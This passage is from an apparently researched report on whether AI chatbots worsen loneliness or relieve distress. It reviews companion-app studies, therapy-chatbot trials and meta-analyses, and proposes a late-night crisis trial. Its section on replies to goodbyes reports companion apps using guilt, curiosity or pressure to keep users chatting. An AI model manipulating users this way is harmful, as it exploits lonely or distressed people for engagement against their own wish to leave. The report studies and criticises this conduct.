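Studies of companion apps have found similar links. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot, but heavier use overall was associated with higher wellbeing. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from it, which suggests that loneliness came first for some. The headline of a Stanford HAI news story,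 *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't establish.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people in person explained most of the link. The effects were tiny, at two or three hundredths of a standard deviation. The study measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so it offers little certainty about which affected the other. Users may have turned to the app because they had nobody to see.

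*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased that use went on to feel more isolated. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first link held. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, so it is plausible but unproven that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other.

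Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how often they use it. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 adults about their motives and, a year later, about problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between their motives and later problematic use than frequency did. That result is partly circular, because the questionnaire counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a symptom of problematic use. The researchers also measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may have had the problem from the start.

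Stronger evidence comes from trials that change what people do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warm and eager for a relationship with some people and cool and formal with others. They also assigned people to discuss either their feelings or politics.

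Over the month, people came to like the warm model less but felt sadder when conversations ended. Wanting the AI more while liking it less was more common among people who discussed their feelings with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cool one, by about one person in every 11. This pattern is an early sign of dependence but isn't enough to diagnose it. Warmth made no difference to loneliness or emotional health. Discussing feelings left people in slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

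The most direct test of whether chatbots cause loneliness is to take them away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

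This is good evidence that chatbot use can make people slightly lonelier. However, participants knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial also excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most reliant on it. It can't show how losing a chatbot would affect someone who has no other source of comfort at 3 a.m.

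### Design choices that hold people or let them go

More warmth doesn't always create more attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and fell when the AI gushed or claimed human experiences. *I am here for you* (2025) compared adolescents' responses to a chatbot that talked like a friend and one that was open about being a machine. The friendly style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable teenagers. A chatbot can be kind without writing "I missed you", which implies that it has feelings and that the user can let it down.

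**Memory.** Kirk and colleagues also gave half the participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but memory had little effect on attachment. It may matter more over months, when a chatbot can draw on a user's whole history. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced controls that let parents turn off memory for a teenager.

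Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that those using voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The advantage shrank with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. But voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 by text, and a comparison at equal use leaves out any harm from that extra time.

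A notification such as "Are you still awake?" could restart a conversation that someone had managed to end. In the questionnaire on emotional bonds with AI, dependence includes expecting the AI to take the emotional initiative, and messages like this encourage that expectation. The safest default is to send no unrequested messages late at night.

**Replies to goodbyes.** Some companion apps make it harder to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had simulated users exchange only a few messages with chatbots on six apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. They counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there, such as complaints that it was too soon to go.

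| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish. With it, the average is 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with an AI for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra messages, not enjoyment. Many people kept replying out of politeness.

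An extra 82 seconds of conversation at 2 a.m. could undo a tired person's decision to sleep, though it would hardly matter in the afternoon. The app can delay them again the next time they say goodbye.

**Break prompts.** In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing a message during long sessions that asked, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither offers to stop for the night. The announcement doesn't report whether people took breaks. Unlike a legally required reminder that the chatbot isn't human, the prompt suggests stopping, but someone in distress can dismiss it with one tap.

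A session limit ends the conversation after a set time or number of messages. The two weeks without AI in the trial by Zhao and colleagues are a poor guide to the effects of such a limit, because those participants had agreed in advance to stop and few were likely to be in distress. A person who hits a limit in the middle of a crisis may open another chatbot that has no record of the earlier warning signs.

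A late-night slowdown would lengthen the wait between replies. A two-minute wait might give someone time to notice that they are sleepy, but a frightened person could take the silence as rejection. The chatbot would therefore have to explain the delay and return to normal speed at any sign of danger.

### What companies gain from another night

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, which can give their makers a reason to keep people talking. Flourish, a public benefit corporation with no paid extras at the time of the study, had no manipulative goodbyes, and the two facts are probably connected. But manipulative goodbyes can also drive customers away. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

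OpenAI wrote in August 2025, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and said it cares more about whether users get what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe. When people use it for help with spreadsheets, returning is a fair sign that it's useful. But someone who comes back every night because they can't cope alone would look just as satisfied by that measure.

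Training can favour attachment even if nobody intends it. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run.

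Companies can also train models to discourage emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. In its example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that it can't replace people. The reply ends by asking why talking to ChatGPT feels easier. The answer might reveal a fear of being judged, but the question also keeps the conversation going.

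### 2:40 a.m., after ninety minutes

Suppose a man lost his job on Friday and has told nobody. He has been typing for ninety minutes, more than three times the daily average of the heaviest user in the MIT trial. The chatbot has asked about suicide, and he has said plainly that he isn't thinking about it. The chatbot has also helped him write a message to his brother, which he wants to send at eight. At 2:40 a.m. he writes that he is going round in circles.

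If the chatbot asks, "What do you think is underneath that?", he will probably try to answer, and at 3:15 he will be awake with something new to worry about. The same question might have helped an hour earlier.

An abrupt cut-off would read, "You have reached tonight's limit. Please return after 7 a.m." This leaves him alone with his worry, and because he has just lost a job, he may feel dismissed again. Kirk and colleagues found tentative evidence that cold endings are harmful. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

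The chatbot might do better to close with "I think you're right, and more talking probably won't solve this tonight. You've written to your brother, and you can send it at eight. Put the phone across the room and rest, even if you don't sleep. If you feel unsafe, call 988 or come straight back. Goodnight."

Here the chatbot agrees with something he has already noticed and reminds him of a step he chose himself. It asks him to rest rather than sleep, because he can't force himself to sleep. It ends without a question or a new idea. If he hadn't settled on a time, the chatbot could first ask whether eight o'clock would suit him, then close once he had answered.

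He may write back, "What if he's angry?" The chatbot can reply in one sentence that they can plan for that in the morning, and say goodnight again. If he writes that he doesn't think he'll make it to the morning, the chatbot should stop ending the conversation and ask about suicide again.

This closing is an inference from related experiments, none of which tested it in a crisis. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a plain goodbye let most people leave quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes another experiment, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to have it. That supports preparing the message to his brother, though a man who has just lost his job may find it harder to send.

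### When there is nobody else

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed Americans with recent mental health problems and found that about one in six had no source of support except AI. When a chatbot sets a limit at 2:40 a.m., these people lose the only comfort available, and the limit may confirm their belief that they are too much for anyone.

There is also little evidence that chatbots would make users lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, which found that daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games. The word games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness as much as contact with another person did.

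The discomfort of loneliness helps motivate people to look for company, and a chatbot that soothes it every night may remove that motivation without providing company. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues in which students interacted with a random fellow student or a supportive chatbot, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. A chatbot can make people feel better right after a conversation and still leave them just as lonely over time.

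In the same Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are better than nothing for someone who is starving. She worries about people who let the chips replace better food. She also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, the group for whom both arguments matter most.

The disagreement depends on whether a person would turn to someone else if the chatbot did less. The man with a brother might, but someone with nobody would probably lie awake, and a fixed time limit would ignore that difference. It makes more sense to end each conversation when it has stopped helping, keep the chatbot available if things get worse, and respond to the pattern over several nights. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could point out that this is the fifth night in a row and ask what would make the evenings easier.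 For someone with nobody to text in the morning, the next step might be a support group that meets on Thursday, and they may still need the chatbot before then.

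## Whether chatbots reduce distress: the trials

People often feel calmer after talking to a chatbot, but some would have calmed down anyway. Randomised trials can measure the chatbot's own effect. In the trials so far, chatbots have modestly reduced symptoms of depression over a few weeks. Their effects on anxiety have been weaker and less consistent. Very little of this evidence comes from people in a crisis, and even less from people in a crisis at night.

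### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing a therapy chatbot called Therabot since 2019. It writes its own replies, and its developers trained it on example therapy conversations written by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. On average, they used it for about six hours.

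Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These widely quoted figures compare users with their own starting scores, and the difference between users and people on the waiting list was smaller. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, fell over four weeks by 6.13 points among users of the chatbot, Therabot, and by 2.63 points among people who were waiting. About 43% of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot.

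The remaining 3.5 points may still overstate Therabot's effect. Participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the chatbot. People who have just received a new treatment tend to expect it to work, while people on a waiting list may be disappointed or delay seeking other help. The gains were still present at the eight-week check, but users still had Therabot then, so the trial didn't test what happens after people stop using it.

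Staff also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice. The correction rate was low, at roughly one for every 2,000 messages users sent, but the chatbot had a clinical team behind it, which someone typing to ChatGPT alone at night does not have. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

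Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, and further trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Heinz and Jacobson, the senior researcher, have founded a company to release it.

### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show whether its training in therapy mattered or whether any decent chatbot would have done as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, addressed this question with 147 adults in three groups. One group used ChatMind, which guides people towards small, practical solutions. Another talked to ChatGPT, mostly running on GPT-4o, three times a week about whatever was bothering them. The third only filled in questionnaires.

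After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had improved 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with questionnaires alone. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. Both PHQ-9 gains were below 3.3 points, which researchers commonly treat as the smallest difference that matters to a patient, and Therabot's 3.5 points was only slightly above that threshold.

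The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of more than two points in either direction. Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% were missing at the end, but its table gives 52%. There was no later follow-up.

*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), a pilot trial with 60 Afghan women, compared ordinary GPT-4, a waiting list, and GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgemental and sensitive to trauma. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more in the group using the instructed GPT-4 than in the other two. The groups were so small that a few women could have changed the result, and newer models may behave more like the instructed version by default.

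### What the combined trials show

Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale before they combine them:

**effect size = difference between the groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores**

In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatMind had a 2.67-point advantage. Dividing that by the standard deviation of about 5.7 points gives an effect size of 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

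*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent meta-analysis, found an effect size of 0.31 on depression. This means the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 62% of the comparison group; with no benefit, it would be 50%. On the PHQ-9, the difference would be a little under two points. This average can include people who improved a lot and others who didn't improve at all.

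Three other reviews covered narrower groups of trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included only trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their own replies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included only trials of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in adults who already had symptoms. The newest, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. Positive numbers in the table favour the chatbot.

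| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety | At later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues: all chatbots | 39 | 0.31 | 0.28 | Not combined |
| Zhang and colleagues: generative chatbots | 14 | 0.30 for all symptoms together | Included in the 0.30 | Not combined |
| Gong and colleagues: CBT chatbots | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.32 for depression, no clear effect on anxiety |
| Yuan and colleagues: CBT chatbots | 10 | 0.40 | 0.03, no clear effect | Not combined |

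The reviews share many trials, so their agreement on depression is weaker evidence than it looks. Their effect sizes differ partly because they included different groups of people. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 among people with a clinical condition, 0.34 among people with milder symptoms, and 0.07 among everyone else. People who aren't depressed have little room to improve, so a review that includes them will find a smaller average effect.

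That pattern offers some hope for people in worse distress, but the trials are poor. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 to be at high risk of bias, mostly because participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves. They also found signs that trials with disappointing results on depression had gone unpublished. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. Their follow-up results come from only eight or nine trials, which checked on people one to six months later.

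Company ties are also common. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the Flourish app, and two of the paper's authors work for the app's maker. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. He also led the study that found no manipulative goodbyes on Flourish. Researchers without such ties recruited the trial's participants and collected its data.

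Results also vary widely between chatbots. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect of a generative chatbot in a new setting could range from a large harm (−0.85) to a very large benefit (1.67). Sohn and colleagues analysed generative chatbots separately and found no statistically significant benefit, but they had only a few trials.

Most of the evidence still concerns older chatbots, which choose from replies that people wrote in advance. Eight of the ten trials in the newest review tested these chatbots, and none tested Therabot. One of the eight was the 2017 trial of Woebot. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that students' depression improved more over two weeks with Woebot than with information alone (an effect size of about 0.44), but their anxiety did not. Scripted chatbots are less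 likely to give a dangerous reply but also less able to respond to an unexpected message, so the trials are only a rough guide to the benefits and risks of ChatGPT.

A 2024 survey of Replika users is often cited as evidence about suicide because some of them credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve attention, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and without a comparison group the survey can't show whether Replika stopped them. The survey also covers an older version of the app.

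### What a two-week score misses

People filling in the PHQ-9 rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" to "nearly every day", so one terrible night in 14 barely changes their answers. A trial using this measure could therefore find no effect from a chatbot that got someone safely through that night, or find a benefit from one that failed badly that night but helped on the other 13 days.

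People used Therabot more at difficult times, including the middle of the night, but the symptom scores don't show whether those conversations helped. In their study of the Mental app, McAlister and colleagues knew when each session took place but didn't measure symptoms.

A few researchers have studied single conversations. Sohn and colleagues list two such trials, one with 171 students who had mildly stressful problems and one with 60 people waiting for treatment for an eating disorder. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised study that measured stress before and after one AI-generated activity and compared the activity with an established online CBT exercise. The researchers had a plan for anyone at risk of serious distress, but no participant was. Researchers can measure distress around a single conversation, but these studies don't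 show what happens when the person is in a crisis.

### The people trials leave out

None of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed recruited people because they were suicidal, and many researchers exclude suicidal people. The eligibility rules for the Therabot trial come from its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. Veeva's *Therapy and tech study* describes a planned group of 204 people, some of whom will use a chatbot alongside their usual therapy.

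| Study | People it excluded |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Those in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | Anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition |
| Safespace | Students who scored above 20 on the PHQ-9 or above 0 on its self-harm item, and those whom counsellors judged to be at high risk |
| Chatbot alongside therapy | Anyone ever hospitalised for suicidality, or ever diagnosed with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder |

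Safespace's rule is especially strict. It excludes anyone who scores above 0 on the self-harm item, which means having such thoughts on at least several days in the past two weeks. This rules out people with passing thoughts as well as those in immediate danger. Therabot's rule is looser, and people with suicidal thoughts could take part if they weren't in treatment for them. Some participants did express such thoughts, but the group average can't show how they fared.

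These studies have good reason to exclude some people, since a small research team may have nobody awake at 3 a.m. to respond to an emergency. But the people excluded can still open ChatGPT that night, so excluding them mainly protects the study.

Even when people at risk do take part, researchers may not record what goes wrong. In 23 of the 39 trials, Sohn and colleagues found no report of systematic safety monitoring or harmful events, and without such monitoring a trial can't show that a chatbot is safe.

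### Compared with what?

Talking to a chatbot could be worse than talking to a therapist and still much better than lying awake alone, so the right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make.

A therapist is the right comparison for a health service considering replacing appointments with a chatbot. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing a chatbot with the same amount of in-person therapy. Such a trial would be less informative about chatbot use at night, when few people can reach a therapist.

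A helpline is a better comparison for someone in a crisis, because many helplines are open all night. Zhang and colleagues include a trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for 124 parents in Hong Kong, but the parents were recruited from schools rather than a crisis service. Many people avoid helplines, so a fair trial would have to count those who were offered a call and declined it, since the helpline did not help them.

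Many people would probably use a search engine if they had no chatbot. A search engine can show a helpline notice and reliable health information, but it can't ask what has happened. Comparing the two would show how much the conversation itself adds, especially for someone with health anxiety, who may get trapped in seeking reassurance from either one.

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot at night is having nobody to talk to. The closest comparison in most trials is a waiting list, but people on a waiting list can still call a friend or open another chatbot. Refusing to answer someone in acute distress just to create a comparison group would be wrong.

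Gong and colleagues found that chatbots' effect on depression was 0.60 against active comparisons and 0.49 against waiting lists and similar groups, a difference that could be chance. However, the active comparison was often an e-book or educational material, so the result doesn't show that chatbots work as well as counsellors.

If a company's chatbot will answer people in distress anyway, the most useful trial compares two kinds of reply. But the better reply could still be worse than a phone call, so at least one group should have an easy way to reach a person.

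### A trial at the moment of need

Such a trial is feasible. The Koko experiment has already randomised people whose posts suggested a crisis and followed them up within hours. A fuller version for chatbots might work like this:

1. Adults who already use a chatbot at night sign up during the day. They give their location, a phone number and, if they wish, the name of someone to contact.
2. The trial begins when a participant opens the chatbot late at night and rates their distress at 7 or more out of 10.
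3. Chance assigns them to the chatbot's usual reply, a bridge conversation, or an offer to bring a trained counsellor into the chat. Everyone also gets a helpline number.
4. Clinicians are on duty throughout. Anyone who may be about to act on suicidal thoughts goes straight to one of them, whichever group they are in.
5. Researchers measure distress within the hour, sleep that night, contact with another person the next day, and self-harm over the following six months.

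Each participant should receive the same type of reply throughout the trial. Switching every night would require fewer people, but a bridge conversation on Monday might lead someone to call their sister on Thursday, and researchers would attribute the call to the wrong type of reply. They also couldn't link self-harm months later to one type of reply.

The number of people a trial needs varies widely across the four outcomes. The table shows the numbers for comparing two types of reply, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The rates of contact and self-harm are invented.

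| Outcome | Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Distress within the hour | Effect size of 0.3 | About 175 |
| Hours of sleep that night | Effect size of 0.3 | About 175 |
| Contact with a person the next day | Rise from 20% to 30% | About 290 |
| Self-harm within six months | Fall from 5% to 4% | About 6,700 |

If only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions, as on Koko, researchers would have to enrol about 425 people in each group to get 175 answers on distress per group. A university and a chatbot company could run a trial of that size. A trial large enough to measure self-harm would need several countries or a very large company, so smaller trials should record self-harm as a warning sign and not claim to have shown that a reply prevents it.

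All four outcomes matter because one can improve while another gets worse. A long, absorbing conversation might lower distress by 2 a.m. but leave the person with three hours less sleep. A bridge conversation might feel harder at the time but lead to a call the next morning. Researchers should decide in advance which outcome counts most, because otherwise they could pick whichever makes the chatbot look best.

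A follow-up question sent an hour later might wake someone who has just fallen asleep, so it should appear silently. Researchers shouldn't assume that a person who doesn't answer is asleep. With permission, they could use a sleep tracker or the phone's activity to help them check, and a clinician could call anyone who had seemed to be in danger and then stopped replying.

### Ethical objections

People in acute distress may be unable to weigh the risks of an experiment. Signing participants up in advance largely solves this problem, especially if they can leave with one tap during a crisis. But it also makes the sample less typical, because people who plan ahead for a bad night may be more willing to accept help.

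A harder objection is that nobody should leave a suicidal person's care to chance. But as with staged safety updates, nobody yet knows which reply is safer, and all participants would have the helpline number and a clinician on duty. An independent board should be able to see the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. Starting with people in acute distress who report no suicidal intent could help the team find problems before suicidal people take part.

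If the clinicians serving as backup catch every dangerous reply, the chatbot will look safer than it would without them. Researchers could reduce this bias by recording each time a clinician intervened as a separate outcome, as the Therabot team did, and by saving the reply the chatbot would have sent next. Independent clinicians could then judge those unsent replies. This wouldn't show how the person would have reacted, but deliberately sending a dangerous reply to find out would be indefensible.

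A trial of this kind would ask a few hundred people first, keep someone awake to help them, and publish the results. Some people will object that any such trial treats users as test subjects, but chatbot companies already change how their products answer people in distress, often for millions of users at once and without asking them.
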